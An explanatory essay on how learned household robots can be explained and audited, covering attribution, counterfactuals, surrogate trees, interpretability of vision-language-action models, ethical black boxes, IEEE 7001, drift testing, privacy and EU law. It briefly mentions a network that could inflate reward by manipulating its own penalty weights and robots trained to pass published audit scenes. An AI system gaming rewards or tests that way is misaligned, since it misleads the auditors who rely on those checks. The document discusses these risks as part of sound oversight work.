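An engineer can read every number in a learned model, even if there are billions and none are labelled, then change one and run the model again on exactly the same inputs. People can't be inspected this way. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning and in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a trained network compute) therefore think that a robot can learn its manners freely and people can still find out why it behaves as it does. In their view, the robot doesn't have to store any norms, and engineers only need access to the policy and a tool that turns its calculations into an explanation people can use.

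Most of these tools give post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the policy has learned or acted. Others make part of the policy readable from the start. The toy robot is simple enough to illustrate several of them. The robot that had Lesson A before Lesson B ended with weights of −0.25 on people and −0.5 on music, and it does not vacuum when its score is below −0.3. One evening there are guests and music is playing, so the score is −0.75. The robot waits, and the pleased hosts ask why.

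### Dividing the decision among the inputs

Feature attribution starts from a single decision and the inputs that led to it, and gives each input a share of the result. In one common method, integrated gradients, software moves the inputs in small steps from a baseline $b$ to their actual values $x$ and measures at each step how strongly the output $F$ reacts to each input. The share of input $i$ is

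$$\text{share}_i = (x_i - b_i) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \text{ along the way}$$

The toy robot's reaction to each input is that input's weight. If the baseline is an empty, silent room, people contribute −0.25 and music −0.5, so music accounts for two thirds of the score. If the baseline is an empty room with music playing, which might be normal in this household, music contributes nothing and people contribute the whole −0.25 difference. Both calculations are right, but someone who hears only the second will think that the robot waited because of the guests.

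When the input is a camera image, the shares form a heat map of the picture, or saliency map. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, make such maps by blurring random patches of the image and recording how much the robot's intended movement changes. The score of patch $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Nq} \sum_{k=1}^{N} h_{k,i}\, \lVert a_k - a \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the movement the robot would make with the clear image, and $a_k$ is the one it would make with the $k$-th blurred version. The value $h_{k,i}$ is 1 if that version blurs patch $i$ and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of blurred versions (usually 100), and $q$ is the chance that any given patch is blurred.

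Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that controls a simulated robot arm, with 41 tasks and 25 trials per task, repeated for five random seeds. The arm succeeded less often when a higher proportion of the most influential patches lay in irrelevant background, with a correlation of −0.77 at the best of five cut-offs. The maps therefore contain real information about the policy. They were also more faithful than maps of the network's attention weights, which take much less computation to produce. When the researchers altered the background, changes in their maps had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 with changes in the arm's movement, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for the attention maps. But one map took 5.18 seconds to produce, about 65 times as long as one decision, so engineers can use the method only after the robot has acted.

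The method assumes that there is one best movement. If a robot could politely pass a couple on either side, a single blurred patch might make it switch sides, and the map would then mark the patch as important even though it has nothing to do with the couple. A heat map also shows which part of the scene affected the robot's movement, but not why. We would expect a bright spot on two guests whether the robot responded to their conversation or only to their distance or size.

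Choosing a different tool can also change the result. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, examined four models that guide a robot through a building by following written directions. At 200 decision points, the researchers marked the parts of the image that a person would consider important for the next move. Of the 1% of pixels that the blurring method rated most influential, 48% to 66% lay in the marked areas, depending on the model. With integrated gradients, the range was 42% to 52%. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to cues that people find irrelevant as to relevant ones, perhaps because the models learned shortcuts. A low percentage could also mean that the tool misidentified the influential pixels, and an auditor who has only the tool's map of those pixels cannot tell which explanation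 is correct.

A third method located objects such as stairs and doors well but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", because no object in the picture corresponds to it. A social instruction such as "wait your turn" would presumably be no easier to map.

### Finding out what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from the same situation and looks for the smallest change that would have made the policy $\pi$ act differently:

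$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$$

If the music were off, the toy robot's score would be −0.25 and it would vacuum. If the guests left but the music stayed on, the score would be −0.5 and it would still wait. The accurate explanation is therefore that it waited because of the music. A host wouldn't accept this as a good reason, because vacuuming is rude only when guests are there. The robot also won't vacuum an empty room while the radio is on.

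The best argument for technical tools is that they can reveal faults people have no reason to suspect. The hosts thought the robot was considerate, and a robot that only copied human explanations would have told them that it was waiting for their guests. With the counterfactual, an engineer can find what the behaviour really depends on and correct it before anyone notices that the kitchen never gets cleaned during the morning news.

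Counterfactuals become less clear as the number of inputs grows. The living-room network has 29 inputs, so many small changes might reverse a decision. Some of these would be physically impossible, such as moving one guest without changing any of the distances to other people. If software reports only one of the changes, the user has no say in which one. When the input is an image, even more changes might reverse the decision, including changes to pixels that are too small for a person to notice.

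Changing an input is also different from changing the world. If somebody really turned the music off, the guests might start talking or go home, and several inputs would change together. To predict this, engineers need a causal model, which represents what affects what. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review such models for robots and arrange them on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from seeing to doing to imagining. In a home where music mostly plays at parties, seeing and doing come apart:

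$$P(\text{people} \mid \text{music}) > P(\text{people} \mid do(\text{music}))$$

The left side is the probability that people are present when the robot hears music. The right side is the probability that they are present if someone switches the music on, which does not cause guests to arrive. The top of the ladder concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different, given everything that did happen.

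A causal model consists of variables and the links between them, drawn from data or from an engineer's knowledge. To answer a question such as "Why did you do this instead of that?", software sets one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it. The model fails if a link is wrong or a variable is missing. For example, a model with no variable for conversation cannot attribute anything to conversation. Even an accurate model of the living room could be a poor model of the robot, which may have learned to treat the music itself as the problem.

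Few of the causal methods in the review deal with learned behaviour of this sort. Marfil and colleagues list nine typical approaches, of which six can answer questions about doing and three about imagining. They say that much of the field explains plans. In one example, a robot has to pick up a trolley, and a graph shows that it can load the trolley itself or ask a person to do so if space is tight. The researchers who built the graph adjusted its settings by hand. Only one of the nine approaches is applied to black-box models, and it uses trees of linear formulas to produce counterfactuals in real time.

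### Copying the policy into a tree

Another approach is to train a simpler model, the surrogate, to imitate the policy and then explain the surrogate. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The training data are situations together with what the policy does in them, and the software looks for the tree $\hat{\pi}$ that disagrees with the policy $\pi^*$ as little as possible:

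$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(s^*, a^*, \pi)]$$

$\Pi$ is the set of permitted trees, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much a tree disagrees with the policy, which takes action $a^*$ in situation $s^*$. To explain a decision, the software lists the questions and answers that lead to it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains the tree in rounds, adding situations that result from the tree's own decisions, because a small mistake may otherwise lead to a situation where the tree was never trained to imitate the policy. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes several similar programs, including VIPER, which extracts trees from neural networks, and ECLAIRE, which extracts if-then rules.

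A tree for the toy robot needs only one question, "Is music playing?" If so, the robot waits, and if not, it vacuums. This tree matches the robot in all four possible situations. But suppose the recordings come from a home where guests and music always occur together. "Are people near?" then matches every recording equally well, so the training program has no basis for choosing between the two questions. If it picks the wrong one, the hosts will get a false explanation that sounds reasonable and matches all the recorded behaviour. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges this limit, describing the path through the tree as rules that the agent "may have reasoned with", since the tree only approximates the agent's policy.

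Engineers can avoid this problem by using the tree itself as the policy. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) presents a way to learn such trees by trial and error. Its example is a household robot whose owner goes on a diet, opens the robot's settings and changes the relevant part of what it has learned. *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023) used the method to train a robot that picks one of 12 actions based on eight features of its surroundings. When a user asks what the robot would do, a program follows the tree using the current values of those features and reports the action it reaches. The answer has to be faithful because the robot uses the same tree to act.

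A tree like this needs named inputs, because a tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be as hard to read as a neural network. Another system therefore has to turn the camera image into facts such as "a guest is nearby", and it can make the same mistakes as the systems that supply facts to explicit norms. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the work behind this method claims its trees are easier for people to interpret but did not test this on people.

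### Trade-offs and selected examples

A robot that learned from rewards acts on estimates of future reward, and reward decomposition splits these estimates into parts. If the reward is a sum $r = r_1 + \dots + r_n$, the software can estimate separately how much of each part an action $a$ in situation $s$ will bring:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

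As in the planner for explicit norms, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the engineers had rewarded a robot for clean floors and for the comfort of guests, and the estimates were these:

| Action | Clean floor | Guests' comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot waits because it estimates that waiting will lose 2 points of cleanliness but save 4 points of comfort. An owner can understand this explanation and object that comfort should count for less on the morning of a party.

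Most robots' rewards do not split so neatly. According to *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), the typical robotic task gives one signal for success or failure. That study instead links rewards to properties of objects, such as shape and colour, and explains only high-level decisions. The ratings in the living-room experiment are also single numbers that already combine noise, closeness and everything else the rater considered. Software can try to find a split by itself. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier work that counts a split as meaningful if each part can be obtained and a policy that pursues one part does not also collect the others. Comfort and quiet would probably fail this test, because a robot that pursued either would get most of the other. Labels can also mislead, because if the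 engineers measured "comfort" as distance from people, the table above explains a decision about distance.

Some researchers skip the calculation and teach people the policy by example. The software picks a few informative episodes from many recorded or simulated ones and shows them to the user, who has to work out the pattern. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) builds on studies in which the demonstrations gradually become harder and learners take tests along the way, with extra demonstrations for those who answer wrongly.

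People can learn the wrong pattern from a good selection of clips. If the toy robot's owners watched it wait during three parties and vacuum on three quiet mornings, nearly all of them would conclude that it waits when guests are present. To learn that it was responding to the music, they would need to see it waiting in an empty room with the radio on. The software would include that clip only if it had already compared the effects of people and music.

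### Naming the variables in the middle of a network

An engineer who doesn't trust explanations made afterwards can build a network in which all or some of the information passes through a few variables with names. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, did this for a robot that keeps learning, which makes their study one of the most relevant to household robots. The network compresses 90 laser readings into a short list $z$ and calculates two further numbers from it, $m = (\text{safety}, \text{efficiency})$. The robot then moves according to

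$$a = \pi(z, m, s)$$

where $s$ describes the robot's own state and its target. A separate program turns $m$ into weights for five parts of the reward, which penalise such things as slow driving, turning and coming too close to obstacles.

Under this arrangement, the network could have earned more reward by setting $m$ to make the penalties small, without driving any better. Qin and Zhao therefore trained the part that produces $m$ separately, using only the basic reward for reaching the target quickly and without a collision.

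The robot learned four simulated courses in sequence, each with more obstacles than the last. After training on the fourth, it succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts on each course, while a comparison method with no protection against forgetting succeeded in 42% to 80%. To show that the variables were meaningful, Qin and Zhao followed one run on the fourth course. At the start, safety was 0.46 and efficiency was 0.54. When the robot had to turn close to obstacles, the weight on the turning penalty fell from 0.68 to 0.35 and the weight on the collision penalty rose to 0.73. Near the target, with obstacles close by, safety rose to 0.76.

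These numbers change roughly as one would hope, but a single run is weak evidence, and the researchers themselves judged whether the values made sense. The formula for the action also contains $z$, so the robot can respond to something in the laser readings that neither "safety" nor "efficiency" reflects. The reward weights shaped the learning but do not appear in the formula, so reporting that the collision penalty was high at a given moment does not establish that it caused the movement.

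Another of their experiments, set in a narrow corridor, raises a further doubt. A robot that imitated an example policy throughout its training succeeded about as often as the standard version. The standard version's variables favoured efficiency, which suits a corridor, but the imitator's always favoured safety. Qin and Zhao take this as a sign that the imitator had absorbed a bias from the policy it copied. An owner who saw only that both robots got down the corridor could not tell which set of variables to trust.

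No people appear in the courses they describe. For a social robot, the named variables would have to be things like "these two are talking" or "this person wants to get past". Some systems for moving through crowds come close. Alyassi and colleagues mention two that are trained on extra tasks to better anticipate where pedestrians will go. Other systems pass a list of numbers from a high-level policy to a low-level one, but these numbers have no names.

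### Inside the models that turn images into actions

Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, foundation models that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models have no built-in named variables between input and output, so researchers look for equivalents after training. Work on this grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of it with robot arms.

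The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula trained to predict some fact, such as the position of the gripper, from a layer's activations (the numbers that the layer produces while the model runs). Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes to recover information about the robot's state and actions from four models. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues kept a simulated arm and a real one closer to set limits by making small adjustments to the activations, which added about 1% to the computing time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) had already found directions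 in a network's activations that correspond to the speed and direction of movement and that influence which action the robot chooses.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show that information can be present in a model but have little effect on what it does. They ran more than 420,000 trials with five such models and one that takes no instructions. In every model that takes instructions, a probe could identify the type of instruction given with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told one of the models not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. In most of the models, the instruction mattered mainly when the scene left it unclear what to do. This is worrying for social behaviour because many norms are prohibitions, and an auditor might find "do not vacuum" clearly represented inside a robot that is about to vacuum.

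In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the model while it worked on a different task in a different scene. One widely used model, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, heading for places where the objects no longer were. Two other models did so only a little more than half the time. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. With the copied activations, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on nothing. The apparent skill of picking up an object was closer to a skill of going to a particular spot.

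It is also hard to show that a model does not use a concept. Grant and colleagues switched off individual features (patterns of activation that each seemed to represent one concept). Depending on the model, this made no difference in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because several features represent the same concept.

Much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

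$$x \approx b + \sum_{i} \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{with most } \alpha_i = 0$$

Each $u_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, $\alpha_i$ is how active the feature is at the moment, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers then try to name the features. In earlier work by Swann and colleagues, people looked at the episodes in which a feature was active and wrote down what they had in common. At most one feature in ten was general, and the rest responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes.

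In November 2026, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues argued in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that this result was due to the method. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and kept the name only if this also held in runs that were not used to choose it. Many features passed. The researchers then forced named features to stay highly active while a simulated robot worked. In the model OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, raising the share of such steps from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, it moved the arm the opposite way. Forcing the feature for one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues say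 that the name still identifies the right quantity and that π0.5 encodes its decisions the other way round. An engineer who relied on the name to correct π0.5 would still have made things worse.

Their main aim was to explain failures. Suppose the gripper closes too soon and misses the bowl. If the feature for closing becomes active while the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, the software reports that the policy decided to close too early, which nobody could learn from watching the arm. The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations did. On π0.5, both methods gave a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one about 99% of the time.

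Identifying what had gone wrong was much harder. With OpenVLA, the explanation gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and on a real robot it did so for 3 of the 8 failures the researchers could check. They blame the list of concepts, which did not cover enough stages of the task. The list would be a bigger problem for manners. A simulator automatically records whether the gripper holds the bowl, but not whether a guest feels ignored. People would have to label these moments, and they disagree about them.

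### Which of these tools have been tried on manners

None of these experiments explained a social norm that a robot had learned. Some other studies come nearer. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) explains how a robot moves among people, but the engineers set the social norms themselves, including a minimum distance:

$$d_{\text{human}} \geq \max\{d_{\text{social}},\, d_{\text{safe}}\}$$

*Immersive Explainability* (2025) uses a learned policy and displays its decisions in virtual reality. The policy receives 15 laser distances and the position of its goal, and training penalised it slightly for coming within 0.4 metres of any obstacle. Its input does not distinguish people from furniture, so no tool could find a reason in the policy that depends on that difference. *Social-LLaVA* (2025) notes that little research has been done on explaining robots in crowded places, compared with research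 on explaining self-driving cars.

The living-room network would be a good place to start, because its inputs all have names and calculating their importance would take seconds. Tjomsland and colleagues examined which features of a scene affected people's ratings, but nobody has yet shown that those features have the same importance in the trained network.

### Whether an explanation survives the next update

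Explanations of a household robot's behaviour can become outdated as the robot keeps learning, but there is some evidence that its basic vocabulary lasts. Makowski and colleagues compared a general image-and-text model with a navigation model that other researchers had trained from it. The navigation model still had the inner elements associated with words such as "left" and "right", even though it had learned to output arrows. Over five episodes, forcing the elements for "left" to be active and suppressing those for "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. However, promoting "forward" and suppressing "turn" reduced left turns by 19.3% and right turns by only 0.8%, so the old meanings had survived unevenly.

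Ahmed and colleagues tested stability in another way. Two sparse autoencoders that started from different random values shared 81% to 83% of their named features. When the researchers refitted the alarm 20 times on resampled data, the concept most responsible for an alarm usually stayed among the top three. The policy stayed the same in both tests, so an owner cannot tell from the results whether a feature keeps its name after the robot has learned something new. Qin and Zhao's policy did change, through four courses, but they showed what its variables meant only at the end, so "safety" might have meant something different after the first course.

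In the toy robot, a single update can make an explanation false. Suppose the software replays the stored Lesson A one night, as engineers do to prevent forgetting. The score for people with music is −0.75 and the target is −1, so the rule lowers both weights by 0.125, to −0.375 for people and −0.625 for music. When guests are present and music is playing, the robot behaves as before. Attribution hardly changes either, with the music's share of the score falling from 67% to 62.5%. But the counterfactual that the robot would clean if the music were off is now false, because guests alone give a score of −0.375 and the robot waits. The tree that tests only for music is wrong in the same situation. Hosts who had learned to switch off the music when they wanted the floor cleaned would find the next evening that this no longer worked, although nobody had corrected the robot.

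## The view that auditors should check conduct and records rather than reasons

If an auditor had approved the toy robot because its explanation was correct, one night of replayed training would have made the approval worthless. Partly for this reason, some engineers and regulators want auditors to rely less on explanations and more on testing how a robot behaves, reading its logs and controlling how far it may change.

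Conduct is convenient evidence because an auditor can measure, for example, how close a robot passes to a toddler without knowing what its network computes. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, and the same test works for a robot with explicit norms and for one with three billion unlabelled parameters.

In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum and colleagues compare auditing an algorithm with certifying a car. Most drivers don't understand combustion engines, but they trust the certificate that the government requires. Auditing and certification could create similar trust in an algorithm that nobody can follow. The comparison works less well for a robot that keeps learning because, unlike an engine, it can change how it works after it is certified. Dignum and colleagues also want robots to be able to justify their decisions. Most supporters of auditing conduct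 and records would like to have reasons too, but don't want every check to depend on them.

### What an ethical black box records

Aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford argued that robots need an equivalent, which they named the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes its use in a robot with an "ethical governor", a module that checks possible actions against ethical rules. The box would record the governor's internal states just before an accident, so an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made the wrong decision. A learned policy usually has no such module, so its box can record inputs and outputs but no readable reasoning between them.

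*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for these recorders. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another gives the number of entries in the log and the dates of the oldest and newest. The other records describe what the robot sensed and did. They can include motor positions, touch and distance readings, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision, with a reason in words. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

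The draft's example is a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision entry is a code for turning left, with the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can check that the reason fits the readings. This would not be enough for a social robot, because a chair and a grandmother's legs might produce much the same readings.

The suggested recording intervals are also long for checking manners. By default, the box records movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre between movement entries, so the log could miss the moment when the robot cut between two people talking.

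When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A picture in the draft's example takes up 307,200 characters, so taking one every ten seconds produces 8,640 pictures a day, or about 2.65 gigabytes. A 64-gigabyte card would hold about 24 days of pictures, which is enough to investigate a recent collision but would not help to explain a habit the robot learned months earlier.

The draft also makes it optional to record the robot's version number and the reasons for its decisions. The log has only one identity record, so there is no standard place to list the versions of a robot that changes every night. The log has a field for the user's command but none for who gave it. Manufacturers can define extra fields, which could fill most of these gaps. Winfield and colleagues offered the draft as a first version for comment.

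### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE (2022), the international engineers' association, published a broader standard for autonomous systems in March 2022, called IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, two of the scales run roughly as follows:

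| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of what happened around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
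| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, while a manufacturer can choose among the levels for users. The investigators' scale starts with records and adds reasons only at level 4. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives a good argument for including reasons when it points out that data recorders in driverless cars showed investigators "only what went wrong, not why".

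Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to an imaginary vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. They set level 3 for investigators and consider levels 4 and 5 unnecessary, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a vacuum cleaner that learns may need a log of its reasons. This is a problem for the view that records can replace reasons, because reasons are hardest to obtain for learned policies.

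A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual might be enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would mislead people, and they want assessors to report the level for each group.

### Auditing a robot that keeps changing

Neither document sets out a full audit for a robot whose behaviour changes from month to month. Such an audit would start with saved copies of the policy. The living-room network has 50,000 parameters and takes up about 200 kilobytes, so saving a copy every night for a year would need only 73 megabytes. For a three-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, nightly copies would need about 2.2 terabytes. Saving only a compact add-on of 120 million parameters would reduce this to 88 gigabytes. The copies must include any part of the policy that is private to the home, because the shared part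 may not work without it.

After each update, software can run the new version through a fixed set of social scenes and compare its actions with those of the approved version. The toy robot, which waits when its score is below −0.3, has only four possible scenes. The nightly replay of Lesson A changed its scores like this:

| Scene | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, no music | 0, vacuums | 0, vacuums |
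| Guests, no music | −0.25, vacuums | −0.375, waits |
| Music, empty room | −0.5, waits | −0.625, waits |
| Guests and music | −0.75, waits | −1, waits |

The test finds the one behaviour that changed without anyone having to interpret the weights. It would also have revealed much earlier that the robot refuses to clean an empty room when the radio is on. Recording the scores as well as the actions gives some warning, since the score for guests without music was only 0.05 above the threshold before the update.

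The test scenes also provide a way to measure and limit change:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{scenes in which the new version acts differently from the approved one}}{\text{all scenes}}$$

The toy robot's drift is 25%. If the limit were 10%, the software would restore the approved version until somebody had reviewed the new one. Drift has to be measured against the approved version rather than the previous night's. Otherwise a robot could change its behaviour in a different 1% of scenes every night and, after fifty nights, act differently in half of them without ever exceeding the limit.

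A single limit on how much the robot's behaviour may change would be too crude for a home. An auditor might allow no change in how the robot passes a crawling baby, but let the family decide how much it talks at breakfast. Someone also has to judge whether the approved behaviour was acceptable to begin with. They should preferably judge it from the position of a person near the robot, because people in virtual reality found the same movements more disturbing from there than from overhead.

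Finally, the audit needs a record of feedback. Each entry would give the time, the person, the scene, the correction, and the versions before and after it. This would distinguish the two toy robots that ended up with identical weights after different lessons. It would also show whether a parent, a visiting child or a remote employee had taught the robot a habit. With the record and the saved versions, an engineer could undo a lesson properly and rerun the test scenes to check the result.

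With the saved versions and complete inputs, an investigator can rerun a decision, which no witness can do, and see whether the action changes when the guests are removed or the music is silenced. Sensor readings taken every two seconds would often be too sparse for this, so the box would have to save the policy's actual inputs around any incident.

### Whether conduct in test scenes carries over to new ones

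A robot may behave well in every test scene and badly in the next one it meets. Statistics can put a limit on this risk, though only under favourable assumptions. If a robot misbehaves in a share $p$ of situations, the probability that it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

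$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.3%. A robot with 50 social encounters a day could still fail about once a week at that rate.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the robot will meet and that the robot stays the same. A fixed set of laboratory scenes is not a random sample of what happens in one family's home in the evening, and each update to the robot makes the old result less relevant. Auditors also cannot test every case. Even if each of the living-room network's 29 inputs could only be yes or no, there would be more than 500 million combinations.

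Results from one setting can also fail to hold in another. The federated method of Churamani and colleagues did well in its original living-room scenes but badly when other researchers adapted it to six settings. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to verify systems that learn, but argue that assessing them is still worthwhile, especially if it exposes gaps in the systems' transparency.

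Supporters of auditing can reply that the set of scenes should grow. Aviation investigators study each accident to prevent a repeat, and auditors could likewise turn each complaint about a robot into a new test. But a crash always gets reported, whereas a family may put up with a mildly rude robot for years. Manufacturers might also train their robots to pass a published set of scenes, so auditors would have to keep some scenes secret.

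Technical explanations can make the tests better. If a counterfactual tool suggests that the toy robot responds to music, the auditor can add a test in an empty room with the radio on. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be faithful, because if it is wrong, the auditor has only wasted a test. The objection therefore defeats a certificate issued once from a fixed set of scenes, but does much less damage to an audit that keeps looking for new scenes. It remains serious for rare, high-stakes decisions. A care robot may have to decide only once whether to tell a daughter about her father's fall, and no reasonable number of tests would cover all the circumstances.

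### When the robot has learned the norm correctly

A robot can also pass an audit because it has learned exactly what people around it expect, even if they expect something bad. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that researchers too often treat norms as descriptions of good behaviour. People follow norms because others expect them to, often despite privately disliking them. Each of the seven troubles suggests something for an auditor to check, though Coggins and Steinert don't write audit tests themselves.

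| Trouble | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | A receptionist robot asks visitors to remove face coverings, which offends some Muslim women | Have people from different groups judge the same scenes |
| Paternalism | A robot ignores commands that contain swear words | See whether users can switch off norms that protect nobody else |
| Tyranny of the majority | A robot follows a norm that 51% of people want and 49% reject | Look at the spread of opinions as well as the average |
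| Pluralistic ignorance | Students binge-drink because each wrongly thinks the others approve | Ask people privately what they want and what they think others want |
| Paths of least resistance | Staff who oppose sexism still choose a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders | Compare the robot's conduct with the values the organisation professes |
| Outdated norms | A robot trained before Covid-19 keeps offering to shake hands | Date the test scenes and ask people to judge them again |
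| Robot-induced norm change | People used to voice assistants give one another more orders | Study the people before and after the robot arrives |

Explanations would not solve these problems. The receptionist robot might correctly report that it asks people to uncover their faces because local visitors expect it, but the practice would still be biased.

The audit can have the same faults as the robot, because people also decide what counts as a pass. Suppose eight people rate an action 4 out of 5 and two rate it 1. The average is 3.4, so the action would pass a test that requires an average of 3, even though the two who object may be the only people it affects. Coggins and Steinert recommend focus groups that ask people whether they really support a norm, and designs that include marginalised people. Both would also improve the choice of test scenes.

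A robot that adapts quickly may mistake one person's bad manners for a change in custom, while one that adapts slowly may keep following a custom after everyone else has dropped it. Auditors who strictly limit how far a robot's behaviour can drift from the approved version prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely. The approved version therefore needs an expiry date, after which people judge the robot's behaviour afresh.

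The last problem is that tests of the robot cannot detect how it changes the people who use it. If a family becomes ruder at dinner because they have grown used to ordering a robot about, the robot's log will record only that it obeyed.

### The privacy cost of records at home

The imaginary vacuum cleaner in the IEEE paper keeps a log with no personal data. A robot that learns manners can hardly avoid recording such data, because an investigator needs to know who was in the room, what they were doing and who corrected the robot. At the interval suggested in the black-box draft, the robot could store 8,640 pictures of the living room a day. The draft does not specify who may look at them or when to delete them.

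If the robot saved only the living-room network's 29 inputs every two seconds, a day's log would take up about 5 megabytes, roughly one five-hundredth of the space needed for the pictures, and would be much less intrusive. But it would also be less useful. The inputs leave out speech, so an investigator could not tell from the log whether the robot had interrupted a conversation. One compromise is to keep detailed recordings inside the robot for a few days and preserve them only if someone reports a problem.

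The feedback record may be even more sensitive than the pictures. It could show that a teenager keeps sending the robot away at two in the morning, or that one parent always reverses the other's instructions. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users' wellbeing. In the smallest group, four academics indicated they would refuse a robot whose data their employer could see. They seemed more willing to accept one that belonged to a healthcare provider. No participant was living with a robot, so the study shows what worries people in advance rather than what they would tolerate.

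Deleting a record does not delete what the robot learned from it. Axelsson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the European right to have personal data erased may be impossible to fulfil when developers have used the data for training. If a former housemate demands erasure and the company deletes only the log entry, the lesson stays in the robot's weights and the auditor can no longer trace it. To remove the lesson too, the company must go back to an earlier version, which requires an archive that the housemate may object to.

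### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses machines whose behaviour is "self-evolving". Its requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment.

Manufacturers must assess foreseeable hazards from changes in the machine's behaviour. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. These rules resemble the audit's limits on change, but they cover physical danger rather than bad manners.

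The Regulation also requires some of the records an auditor would want. Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both logs serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This restriction protects the household's privacy to some extent, but the Regulation gives owners no right to read the logs to find out why their robot bumped into someone.

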